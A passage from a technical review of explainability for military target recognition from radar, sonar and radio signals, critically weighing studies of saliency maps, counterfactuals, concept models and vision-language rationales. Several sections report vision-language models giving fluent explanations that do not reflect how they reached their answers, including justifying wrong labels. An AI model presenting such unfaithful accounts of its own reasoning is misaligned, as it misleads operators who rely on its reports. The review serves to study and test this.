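Every perturbation method has to replace the pixels it hides with something, and integrated gradients need a baseline. Both usually use black. In a SAR image, radar shadows also look black, so blacking out a tank puts a false shadow where the tank was, and blacking out its real shadow changes the image very little.

Belloni and colleagues blacked out the target, the shadow and the clutter in MSTAR images, in every combination, and tested a network that was 98% accurate on complete images. Accuracy fell to 65% when they hid only the shadow, to 27% when they hid only the target, and to about a third when they hid the clutter. They concluded that the network used the shadow least, but noted that the smaller drop could be partly because a blacked-out area resembles a shadow. The shadow did carry information for some vehicles, as the network recognised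 80% of the bulldozers from their shadows alone.

Their results also show that a mostly blank image can still favour one class. The network labelled 97% of the ZIL trucks correctly from the clutter alone. Either the background contained clues to the class, or, as Belloni and colleagues suggest when discussing the truck's occlusion map, the network may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain. In the second case, every map for that class partly records the network's response to missing pixels.

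Speckle is another difficulty. This graininess multiplies the image's brightness instead of adding to it, so it is strongest on the bright metal parts that matter most. Two neighbouring pixels on the same steel plate can differ greatly by chance. Gradient maps score each pixel separately, so they can pick up these differences, while methods that hide whole patches average over them.

Bright scattering points can cause the opposite error. A few very bright pixels may make up much of a vehicle's radar image, and any formula that multiplies by brightness will tend to highlight them, even if the network did not rely on them. Bauer and colleagues applied nine methods to an image of an M35 truck, and all nine highlighted a single bright point at the tip of the vehicle. Some of these methods do not multiply by brightness, so the network probably did rely on that point.

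Bauer and colleagues also compared how much two networks' maps concentrated on the vehicle and on its shadow. The maps for the large VGG16 concentrated more on the vehicle, while those for MNASNet, a much smaller network, showed no clear difference between the two. They warn against reading too much into findings about shadows because many of their methods used a black baseline.

### Methods adapted to radar

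Zhu and colleagues changed RISE to avoid black patches. Their method, C-RISE, fills the hidden part with a blurred copy of the original, G(x):

x′ = x∘M + G(x)∘(1 − M)

The software runs the classifier on 2,000 such images and sorts the masks into four groups, putting together masks that produced similar scores across the ten classes. It adds up the masks in each group to make a map, weighting each mask by its score for the class being explained. It then uses each group's map as a mask and gives more weight to the groups that raise that score most. Blurring alters the image less than blacking out, but it removes the speckle, so the network still receives smooth patches that were absent from its training images.

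C-RISE was tested on 2,636 MSTAR images with a network that was 97.6% accurate. On average, 50.6% of the map's total intensity fell inside a box around the vehicle, compared with 49.8% for Score-CAM and 37.3% for ordinary RISE. The advantage over RISE is large but inconsistent. On the bulldozer, RISE scored 64% and C-RISE 44%. The measure assumes that the classifier was using the vehicle. If a classifier relies on the background, as Shaya found one could, an accurate map would score badly. In a separate test that deletes or restores pixels in order of importance, C-RISE narrowly beat Score-CAM overall (0.556 to 0.527) but did worse on the deletion half.

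Cui and colleagues' method, SCC-CAM, adds noise to the whole image instead of filling in parts of it. The noise has a Rayleigh distribution, a common model of radar clutter, and its strength increases step by step until the classifier changes its answer. The method then measures how much each feature map's response has changed and uses the relative changes as the weights in a class activation map. The idea is that features whose responses collapse when the answer changes were supporting the original answer. The search takes at most about 60 runs. Cui and colleagues argue that the noisy image keeps the statistics of real clutter because adding two Rayleigh signals gives another. The sum is not generally Rayleigh, but the noise is closer to real clutter than a black square is.

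SCC-CAM's measured gains are small. Cui and colleagues kept only the region that each method highlighted and blacked out the rest, so the test had the shadow problem too. On 2,425 MSTAR images, VGG16's confidence fell by an average of 57.2% with SCC-CAM's regions, 59.0% with Score-CAM's and 59.6% with those of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. When they retrained the network on only the highlighted regions, it reached 76.0% accuracy with SCC-CAM's regions and 75.0% with Score-CAM's, compared with 95.6% when trained on complete images. SCC-CAM also did slightly better on most measures in a test with 120 satellite radar images of ships.

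A more elaborate approach changes radar images only in ways that keep them realistic. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, trained an image generator to produce MSTAR-like images from a short list of numbers. The "manifold" is the set of realistic images, a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels. The method computes Shapley values for the numbers in the list, then spreads each value over the pixels according to how strongly that number affects them. The final map blends this result with an ordinary Shapley map.

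Hu, Zhu and colleagues measured infidelity, which is how badly a map predicts the effect of altering the image. Their method scored 0.000071, much better than the 0.0009 of ordinary Shapley values. Grad-CAM had the best score in their table, 0.0000035, although they describe their own method as the best of the seven they compared. They also report subjective ratings from 1 to 10, without saying who gave them. Their method averaged 5.95, ordinary Shapley values 5.70 and Grad-CAM 1.00. Grad-CAM therefore had the best infidelity score but the worst rating, which is a good reason not to choose a method by how its maps look.

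The same objection applies to self-matching maps, which multiply the enlarged feature maps by the radar image to restore fine detail. The version in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first weights each cell of each feature map by its gradient, if that is positive. It then resizes the feature maps and the image to a common intermediate size, multiplies each map by the image, and adds up the results using Grad-CAM's weights.

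Sun and colleagues used images from the Chinese Gaofen-3 satellite, with 1,000 each of container ships, bulk carriers, oil tankers and aircraft. They compared their maps with those of five other methods only by eye, on 14 images. Their maps cover the whole ship and show the pipelines on tankers. But a ship is bright against dark sea, so multiplying almost any map by the image will make it look more like a ship. The detail may therefore come from the image and not from the network's reasoning. Multiplying by the image will also darken shadows, whether or not the network used them.

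Wijeratne and colleagues also judged their maps by eye. Their graph network finds the points that contribute most in each layer and traces them back to the original pixels. In their examples of correct answers, the highlighted pixels were on the vehicle and its shadow. When the network mistook a BTR70 for a BMP2, the error with the close percentages described earlier, the highlighted pixels were scattered over the background. When it mistook a T72 tank for a BRDM2, hardly any were on the tank.

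Wijeratne and colleagues advise commanders to allow for the influence of the background when the classifier is wrong, but commanders don't know when it is wrong. A scattered saliency map might serve as a warning if such maps appear with most wrong answers and few right ones. The paper shows only a few examples and gives no counts, so we can't tell how often the warning would be correct.

*LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) uses LIME to improve the classifier itself. A recogniser in service will encounter new types of vehicle, and retraining it on those alone tends to make it worse at recognising the old ones. Engineers therefore add a few stored images of the old types to the training data. Oveis and colleagues turn LIME's output into a measure that separates reliance on the target from reliance on the background, and use it to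 choose which images to store. They report that this improved performance on MSTAR. They also suggest showing the measure to operators next to the classifier's score. A single number would be quicker to read than a heat map, and an operator could use it without knowing how to read radar images.

### Sonar images and mine hunting

Sonar images share many of these problems. They are grainy and usually grey, and a black patch can be mistaken for an acoustic shadow. According to *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), automatic recognition is still hardly accepted in mine warfare, although it performs nearly as well as human experts.

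Natarajan and Nambiar applied LIME to sonar images from four public sources. Their 2,989 images include 1,334 of fish, 753 of shipwrecks and 167 of mines. The best of their eleven networks reached 98.88% accuracy on the balanced data, but there are two reasons to distrust that figure. They balanced the classes by adding altered copies of the rarer images before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same image could end up in both. All the mines also came from one source and all the fish from another, so the network could have learned to tell the sources apart, for instance by texture or contrast, without learning what a mine looks like. Saliency maps are well suited to checking for this kind of mistake, since they might show the network relying on empty seabed.

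Researchers have also compared saliency methods on sonar images used for mine hunting. In the master's thesis *Can we trust this prediction?*, Van Looy adapted LIME, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM to a classifier that separates mine-like contacts from other objects in side-scan sonar. *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification* (2025) cites earlier mine-warfare research in which perturbation methods did better than backpropagation on greyscale sonar images. Bauer and colleagues similarly found that, on radar images, occlusion maps were far less noisy than most of the others and more closely confined to the target.

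In the mine-warfare research, the perturbation maps also agreed with how human operators reason. This agreement makes a map plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model, and it doesn't guarantee that the map will help operators. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment* describes a trial in which heat maps made sonar operators slower and no more accurate.

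## How do explanations by example, by counterfactual and in words work?

A saliency map marks places in an image, which doesn't help much if the operator can't tell what the marked reflections are. Other methods show the operator a known case, an altered version of the image, or a sentence explaining the result. To compare these methods, suppose a classifier gives a vehicle in a radar image 71% for "missile launcher" and 24% for "cargo truck". The vehicle is a truck carrying long steel pipes, but the operator doesn't know that.

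### Similar cases and influential ones

The simplest example-based explanation shows the training images that most resemble the new one. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly on radar, because speckle or a slight turn of the vehicle changes most of the pixels. The software instead compares the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. If h(x) is that list of numbers for image x, the distance between two images is

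d(a, b) = ‖h(a) − h(b)‖,

and the software retrieves the training images at the smallest distances. For the pipe truck, it might return four launchers and one empty truck, all facing the same way. An operator might notice that the truck carries no load and wonder whether the network ever trained on trucks with long cargo. Another operator might take the four launchers as confirmation. The distance also counts every feature equally, while the class scores do not, so two images can be close because of features that hardly affect the launcher score.

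Prototypes are a few typical images of each class, such as a launcher seen from a particular direction. The 1997 templates were prototypes built into the classifier. If software picks prototypes after an ordinary network has been trained, they show what launchers usually look like, but not why the network gave a particular vehicle its label.

Influence methods estimate how much each training image contributed to the answer. The direct approach is to remove one image, retrain the network and compare the scores, which takes far too long for thousands of images. A common shortcut estimates the change in the score f(x) from removing training image z:

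change ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training images, L(z) is the network's error on z, and H holds the second derivatives of the average training error. All derivatives are with respect to the network's weights. The estimate is rough for large networks. For the pipe truck, the most influential image might show a truck that someone had mislabelled as a launcher. A tester could correct that label and retrain the network, but an operator with three minutes could do very little about it.

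### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The software looks for the small set of examples most likely to lead a learner to the model's own conclusion:

P(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) × P(D) / Σ P_L(Θ | D′) × P(D′)

D is a set of examples, and Θ is the model's answer. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a simulated learner reaches that answer after seeing D, P(D) is any prior preference among sets, and the sum runs over all candidate sets. If three sets are equally preferred and lead the learner to answer "missile launcher" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the software chooses them with probabilities 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The model's answer may be wrong, as it is for the pipe truck, and good examples then teach the operator to expect the wrong label.

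*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work. The software drew 10,000 sets of four training X-rays, each with a correct positive, a correct negative, a false alarm and a miss. It then searched for sets that would almost certainly lead the simulated learner to the classifier's answer. A similar set for the pipe truck would include a truck that the classifier had once labelled a launcher, which is probably the most useful image an operator could see.

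Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. They diagnosed eight X-rays, studied the four examples for each, saw the classifier's saliency map, and predicted its answer. On average, they predicted six of the eight answers correctly. They then saw the classifier's answers for 16 more X-rays and decided whether to certify it for similar images. By design, half the answers were wrong, although the classifier was about 90% accurate overall.

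| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right (64)** | 46 | 18 |
| **Classifier wrong (64)** | 25 | 39 |

The participants clearly told good answers from bad ones, but the study doesn't show that the examples helped them do it. For half of these decisions they saw only a saliency map, and adding examples made no reliable difference. Every condition included some kind of explanation, so the study also can't show whether having one helped. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said they agreed with the classifier, so they had probably misread the X-ray too.

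According to Turek's slides, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose pneumothorax. But the saliency map was the classifier's own map of pneumothorax probabilities, from which it calculated its answer, so anyone who saw a bright patch could guess the answer without learning anything from the examples.

A larger experiment did have a control group. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people which of two categories a classifier would choose for an everyday photograph. Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them. These are the results for 66 people who saw chosen examples with saliency maps and 76 who saw neither:

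| Correctly predicted | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| The classifier's errors | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| The classifier's correct answers | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The overall gain depends on the mix of images, and the researchers used twice as many classifier errors as correct answers. If the rates in the last two rows held for other mixes, explanations would improve predictions only when the classifier was right less than about 64% of the time. With a 90% accurate classifier, explanations would reduce correct predictions from about 80% to 75%.

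Yang and colleagues also found that whole examples helped people predict correct answers in unfamiliar categories, while saliency maps helped them spot errors in familiar ones. Most people are unfamiliar with radar images of vehicles, which is some reason to try examples before saliency maps for these images.

### The smallest change that alters the label

A counterfactual explanation answers a different question: what would have to change for the classifier to label this vehicle a truck? *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) describes the usual search as a minimisation with two terms. In simplified form, the software looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

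loss(f(x′), truck) + λ × d(x, x′).

The loss term is small when the classifier labels x′ a truck. The distance term keeps x′ close to the original image x, and λ sets the weight of that term. Ideally, the operator would see the two images side by side, with a bright line along the vehicle's bed in the original but not in the altered version. The label evidently depends on that line. The operator can then check a camera image or ask someone who knows the area to find out whether the line is a launch tube or cargo.

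In practice, these two terms alone often lead to an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny changes that flips the label without changing anything a person would recognise. With 71% against 24%, the launcher leads the truck by about 1.1 in the network's raw scores. A 128 × 128 image has 16,384 pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the lead changes on average by 0.01 for each unit of brightness in a pixel. If the search shifts every pixel by just 0.01 in whichever direction favours "truck", the lead falls by roughly

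16,384 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.6,

and the label changes. The operator would see two apparently identical radar images with different labels.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They argue that the two differ in whether the change is meaningful. An operator can make sense of a removed launch tube but not of 16,384 tiny adjustments to the image. Software can't measure meaning directly, so most methods require the altered image to be realistic instead.

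One such method, ACE, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes the search as minimising loss(F(x′), truck), where F adds some noise to the altered image x′ and then uses the generator to remove it. The generator restores only patterns like those it learned from real images, so a faint adversarial pattern tends to disappear. The changes that remain look like things the generator has learned, such as a different vehicle body. *CounterFlow* (2026) describes a newer approach that moves the image towards the chosen class while keeping it plausible and close to the original.

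### Why realism is hard to achieve in radar

Erasing the pipes from a photograph means painting in the truck bed behind them. Erasing them from a radar image means removing the bright line and the echoes that bounced between the pipes and the bed, and changing the shape of the shadow. The correct result depends on the viewing angle. To address this, *Φ-GAN* (2025) models each target as a set of point reflectors and requires generated images to be consistent with them. According to *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026), which uses a 3D computer model of the vehicle to prevent the problem, generators trained on few viewing angles produce "physical hallucinations" at the missing ones. Both the images and the 3D model may be missing for an enemy vehicle that few people have photographed.

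A generator's failures are also hard to spot. *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) warns that a generated radar image can look plausible and still have the wrong label or physics. *X-Fake* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that most simulated radar images looked good and had only a few wrong details, which were in the bright scattering points, the vehicle's orientation or the clutter. It also argues that standard image-quality scores don't suit radar because they reflect human vision.

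*X-Fake* uses counterfactuals to explain flaws in simulated images. It takes a simulated image and finds a similar one that a separate network would classify as real, so that engineers can see what was wrong with the original. It searches the settings of an image generator because searching all possible pixel values is too difficult. The same search could in principle turn an image of a launcher into one of a truck, but *X-Fake* does not explain the labels given to operators.

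Even a realistic counterfactual can mislead. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that the image may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier, and that realism can hide the evidence the classifier used. Suppose the classifier called the pipe truck a launcher mainly because of the gravel beneath it. If the generator was trained only on trucks standing on grass, it would change the ground along with the vehicle. The operator would notice the change to the vehicle and miss the change to the gravel.

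### Named parts

Operators talk about vehicles in terms of parts, such as tubes, turrets and wheels. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, an undated Raytheon paper by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, argues that existing explainers don't explain target recognition in these terms. LIME and SHAP rank regions of pixels, and the operator has to work out what those regions mean.

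TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) does use names. For the pipe truck, an engineer would collect images with and without a launch tube and find the direction v in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. The software then calculates

sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v,

which is positive if a small step in the "launch tube" direction raises the launcher score. Stramandinoli and colleagues object that people have to label the examples, and that the method can test only concepts that someone thought of beforehand. If nobody thought to include "long cargo", TCAV can't report it. Other methods, such as ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation, unrelated to the counterfactual method) and StylEx, find concepts automatically, but nothing guarantees that a person will recognise them.

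The paper proposes semantic alignment as a remedy, which would connect the network's features to terms that operators already use. The links could come from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "a missile launcher has a launch tube". The paper offers this only as a concept and notes that a human expert still has to pick out the relevant part of the graph.

The researchers built something simpler. They trained a second network, meant to stand in for a closed model, to count engines on aircraft in satellite images, and applied Grad-CAM to it. Some of the resulting heat maps highlighted wings, tails and engines, but others highlighted the edge of the picture or a single wing, and a version for counting tail fins didn't seem to work. The heat maps also don't name the parts they highlight. According to the paper, the stand-in also learned from the dataset's labels, so it may count engines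 differently from the model it is supposed to explain. The researchers didn't test the method with operators.

Developers can also design the classifier to work from parts of the target. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) describes a network that groups radar reflections into parts and outputs each part's contribution to the answer. Concept bottleneck models go further by computing named features first and then the label from those features. With either design, an operator could see that a single long reflector accounted for most of the launcher score.

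### Written reasons from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. If an operator asks about the pipe truck, the output might be that the vehicle is a missile launcher because a long tube rests on an elevating frame. The operator can read this explanation in seconds, but it may have little to do with how the model produced the label.

*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025), from a project with the US Army Research Laboratory, tested such models on labelling military vehicles in camera and thermal images. Asking for a description of the vehicle before the label usually improved accuracy. On vehicles 1,000 metres away, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.6% when it chose from a list, although that of a smaller model, Phi-3.5-Vision, fell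 from 56.8% to 51.5%. These changes are some evidence that the description can affect the model's answer.

An explanation in words can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. GPT-4o mistook a tank in simulated bad weather for a boat, and its explanation cited the "curved hull and the surrounding water". Nothing in the explanation indicated that the label was wrong, though newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

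A model's descriptions of radar images depend on what it has learned. *SARLANG-1M* (2025) reports that a model without radar training described a radar image as a night scene and its storage tanks as bright lights. Training on radar captions improved its descriptions, but it can also lead a model to repeat those captions. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, every image of a given vehicle type had the same training caption. The model captioned about 98% of test images correctly, and when it was wrong it almost always gave another vehicle's caption word for word. If it mistook a wheeled BTR70 for a BMP2, it would therefore describe the vehicle as "tracked". Even when asked whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, the model nearly always repeated a caption. Its text matches the label but adds no other information about the image.

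Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (Li, Xu and Mu, 2025) describes a dataset of written reasoning about ships, aircraft and other objects in satellite radar images. GPT-4o chose between three possible labels and had to argue for its choice, but not against the others. If the label was wrong, the researchers tried again up to three times with different alternatives, and they kept only the reasoning that led to a correct label. All but 1.68% of the targets eventually got a correct label. But a model guessing at random among three labels would be right at least once in four attempts 80% of the time, so some of the reasoning may accompany lucky guesses. The paper leaves checking by radar experts to future work. A model trained on this data would learn to argue only for the label it chose, but an operator looking at the pipe truck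 most needs to hear the case for "cargo truck".

Researchers often get written reasons by asking a model for its answer first and its explanation afterwards. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) does this and says it ensures that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning under the chosen answer. The explanation will defend that answer, but the model may be making up a justification. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that models answering "why" questions often give coherent stories that the image doesn't support, such as blaming an earthquake for a tilted shelf.

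Counterfactuals can test whether an explanation in words is faithful to how the model reached its answer. If a model cites a launch tube, a tester can edit the tube out of the image and see whether the answer changes. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) applied this kind of test to 120 everyday photographs and questions. An explanation passed only if both the new answer and the new explanation fitted the edit. Five models scored between 0.44 and 0.67 out of 1. Another AI model did the scoring, and changing that judge lowered the best model's score from 0.67 to 0.56, so the figures are approximate.

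*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test on about 5,300 pairs, each made up of a photograph and a question or statement about it. Software removed one object from the photograph in each pair, using about 3,400 different photographs in all. The researchers measured how far the removal shifted the probabilities of eight models' answers, and whether the explanations mentioned the object. If explanations reported what mattered, they would mention objects with large effects more often. On two datasets, the average correlations between an object's effect and its being mentioned were 0.30 and 0.26 for explanations written after the answer, and 0.20 and 0.13 for reasoning written before it. Mistakes in the automatic editing and scoring probably weaken the correlations somewhat. Written reasons carry some information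 about what affected the answer, but far too little for an operator to assume that a launch tube mentioned in an explanation caused the label.

A tester would need to choose the score carefully. On the same photographs, every model scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on a simpler pass-or-fail measure, because removing one object seldom changed the top answer and an unchanged answer counted as a pass. A contractor could quote those scores as evidence of faithful explanations. Running the stricter test on radar images would also require removing a launch tube along with its echoes and shadow, which radar image generators can't yet do reliably.

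## How can classifiers of radio signals and emitters be explained?

Radio receivers often detect transmitters that don't appear on any camera. An operator who doubts the label "missile-guidance radar" then has no outline or shadow to check it against, so an explanation first has to turn the signal into something a person can read.

### Three recognition tasks

Modulation classification identifies how a radio wave carries information. A transmitter can vary the wave's amplitude, frequency, phase (the position within each cycle) or a combination of these. Recovering the message requires knowing the modulation. The modulation can also help identify the equipment, since a drone's video link and a handheld voice radio usually use different types.

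Radar emitter identification determines what type of radar sent a signal, which matters because a ship's navigation radar and a radar that guides missiles call for very different responses. Several radars are usually transmitting at once, so software first sorts the pulses by source, a step called de-interleaving. According to *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings for open-world radar pulse* (2026), the record for each pulse typically holds its arrival time, frequency, width, angle of arrival and amplitude. The sorted pulses then support identification, threat assessment and countermeasures such as jamming.

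Specific emitter identification, or fingerprinting, is the attempt to recognise an individual transmitter. Two radios of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing discrepancies, as *Evaluation of Confusion Behaviors in SEI Models* explains. With a reliable fingerprint, an operator could tell that today's signal comes from the same radar that was aboard a particular ship last week.

### What a radio signal looks like

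Plotted as a point, with I running across and Q running up, each pair of I/Q numbers gives the wave's amplitude and phase at one moment:

amplitude = √(I² + Q²), phase = the angle of the point (I, Q)

Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK), a common modulation, sends two bits at a time by choosing one of four phases. Each choice is called a symbol. With an amplitude of 1, one possible scheme is:

| Bits | Phase | I | Q |
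|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 01 | 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 225° | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 315° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

A constellation diagram shows all the points from a stretch of signal. A clean QPSK signal forms four clusters at the corners of a square. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) forms two clusters opposite each other, and 16QAM, which varies amplitude as well as phase, forms a grid of sixteen. Noise spreads the clusters until they overlap. Engineers give the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power, and at 20 dB the signal has 100 times the noise's power.

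A spectrogram shows how much energy a signal has at each frequency over time. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded two kinds of radar pulse. One sweeps across 40 MHz in 50 microseconds and appears on a spectrogram as a sloping line. The other stays at one frequency for 10 microseconds and appears as a short flat line.

Many classifiers use the raw I/Q samples instead, often 128 pairs at a time. A heat map over them might highlight the Q value of sample 57, which would mean almost nothing to a person. The split between I and Q can also be arbitrary. If the receiver's phase reference is off by 45°, the QPSK point (0.71, 0.71) becomes (0, 1), even though the transmitter did nothing different. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), which is mainly about defending classifiers against attack, calculates separate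 Shapley values for the I and Q parts of each sample. An operator who compared the two values might mistake an effect of the receiver's settings for a property of the signal.

*Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI in the part of a wireless system that handles the signal itself. Xiao and colleagues argue that explanations need to refer to things radio engineers recognise, such as modulation patterns. They find that most existing work applies methods designed for images or text directly to radio.

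### Marking the waveform and the constellation

One remedy is to calculate importance over time and show it on the constellation diagram. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Visualizing Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classifier* (2020) for three networks trained on 11 types of simulated signal. Each sample's I and Q share a single importance score, which avoids splitting importance arbitrarily between the two. The software colours important points red and draws a green line between consecutive points that both score above 0.4, so a viewer can see which movements around the diagram were important.

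Grad-CAM supplied the scores for the two convolutional networks. The third network was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads the samples in order and keeps a running memory of them. For this network, the software searched for a small, smooth mask that hid samples and lowered the score as much as possible. The convolutional networks seemed to rely on the signal's movement between or around the constellation's reference points. The LSTM seemed to rely on samples close to those points, which Huang and colleagues consider similar to how human experts work.

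That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Huang and colleagues used different methods to explain the networks. The mask search penalises large masks, so it would tend to pick out a few separate points whatever the LSTM was doing. They also tried the mask method on one of the convolutional networks, but the search did not converge. They chose the 0.4 threshold and the penalties by looking at the pictures, partly so that the pictures would make physical sense, which favours plausibility over faithfulness.

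Their finding that message content affects classification is more convincing. A QPSK transmitter visits its four points in an order that depends on the data it is sending, so a short recording may miss some of them. When the researchers cut each 128-sample recording in half and retrained the better convolutional network, accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. In one example, half of a QPSK signal visited only two of the four points, and the network classified it as BPSK. The other half visited more of the points and was classified correctly.

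A rough calculation shows why signal length matters. The signals have eight samples per symbol, so 128 samples hold about 16 symbols and 64 samples hold about eight. If each symbol is equally likely to fall on any of the four constellation points, the chance that a signal uses two or fewer of them is about 1 in 11,000 with 16 symbols, but 1 in 43 with eight. An operator could act on this kind of explanation, because a constellation missing two of its points is a good reason to wait for more signal.

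The heat map can also be drawn directly on the constellation diagram. *Dependable modulation classifier explainer with measurable explainability* describes a classifier that takes an image of the diagram as input, with explanations computed from its last convolutional layer. The marked diagram is easier to read than marked I/Q samples, but it doesn't show the order in which the points appeared.

Xiao and colleagues suggest several other methods for modulation classifiers, mostly without reporting experiments. One is DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's response to the signal with its response to a reference input and passes the difference back to individual samples. They recommend DeepLIFT or integrated gradients for networks with LSTM layers. They also suggest calculating Shapley values for whole symbols, short time windows or tiles of a spectrogram. Grouping makes the results easier to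 read and the calculation practical, because 16 symbols have 65,536 possible combinations, while 256 separate I and Q values have too many for any computer to try.

These methods, too, must replace the part of the signal they hide, and it is hard to choose a suitable replacement. A run of zeros looks like a transmitter switching off, and some modulations carry information by switching the signal on and off. Huang and colleagues thought zeros made the signal look unnatural, so they filled the gaps with a small constant.

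Whatever the method, an explanation is only as readable as the features it ranks. *An explainable Grey Wolf optimized extreme learning machine framework for modulation classification* applies LIME to a classifier whose input features come from three image-recognition networks. Those features have no names in radio terms, so ranking them doesn't explain what they represent.

### Predicting named properties first

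Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem because their labels depend only on named properties. Wong and McPherson (2021), in *Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one for radio signals at Intel's AI lab. It consists of two networks:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is 128 I/Q samples, ĉ is a list of five estimated concepts and ŷ is the predicted modulation. The first network, g, is convolutional, with about 9.8 million weights. The second, f, has 5,129 weights and takes only the five concepts as input.

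Four of the concepts are yes-or-no properties: whether the signal is analogue, and whether it varies amplitude, phase or frequency. The fifth describes the order, which is the number of different symbols, as 1/log₂(order), or zero if the signal has no order. The correct values for some of the modulations are:

| Modulation | Analogue | Amplitude | Phase | Frequency | Order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
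| QPSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8PSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 16QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 64QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Two-frequency FSK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| AM radio | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

16QAM and 64QAM differ only in their order value, and the two values are close. The main error for every model in the study, including the plain network, was confusing these two modulations.

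Wong and McPherson compared three ways of training the model. In independent training, the small network learns from the correct concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's estimates. In joint training, both networks learn together, and the final label counts for 30% of the total error. The plain network had almost the same design as g but predicted the label directly. All the networks trained on 90,000 simulated signals from nine classes, one of which was pure noise, at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 to 20 dB. The researchers tested them at the same ratios and just outside that range, from −5 to −1 dB and from 21 to 25 dB.

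| Model | Same noise levels | New noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 86.2% | 68.4% |
| Independent | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Sequential | 86.9% | 70.4% |
| Joint | 87.2% | 68.8% |

The explanations therefore do not reduce accuracy, although the gains at familiar noise levels are small enough that retraining from a different random start might reverse them. The advantage of about three percentage points at new noise levels is more interesting, because concepts may help the network learn properties that hold when the noise changes.

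Joint training gave the best accuracy at familiar noise levels but the least accurate concepts, so a buyer who compared only the accuracy figures would choose the model with the worst explanations. Its order values for 16- and 64-symbol signals merged into a single range. Since no other concept in the list should separate 16QAM from 64QAM, the small network must either have guessed between them or used slight differences in the other concept values. In the second case, a concept such as "phase modulated" would carry information that its name does not suggest.

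With any of the three, the concepts faithfully explain the last step, because f has no other information. They don't explain how g computed them, and g has over 99.9% of the weights. If g mistakes a frequency-modulated signal for a phase-modulated one, the operator will see a neat explanation for a wrong label. But an operator who knows from another source that the transmitter uses frequency modulation can reject the concept, or correct it by hand and run the small network again.

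Wong and McPherson also tested the concepts on six modulations that were not in the training data. The model still did well at telling analogue from digital signals and at detecting amplitude and phase modulation, but its estimates of frequency modulation and order got worse. The hardest signals were wideband FM, GFSK and MSK, the only frequency-modulated types among the six. The training data had only two such types, so the model had probably learned to recognise those two rather than frequency modulation in general.

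The study did not test whether the full model could name the new modulations. The small network had no label for them and would first have needed retraining on their concept values. Concepts could still be useful for an unknown signal, because "phase modulated, 16 symbols" gives an operator more information than a confident but wrong choice from nine familiar labels. But the concepts have to be right, and the model's concept predictions failed on half of the new types. The signals were also simulated, with added noise but no fading or reflections, so the model could perform worse on real signals.

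### Transparent pipelines

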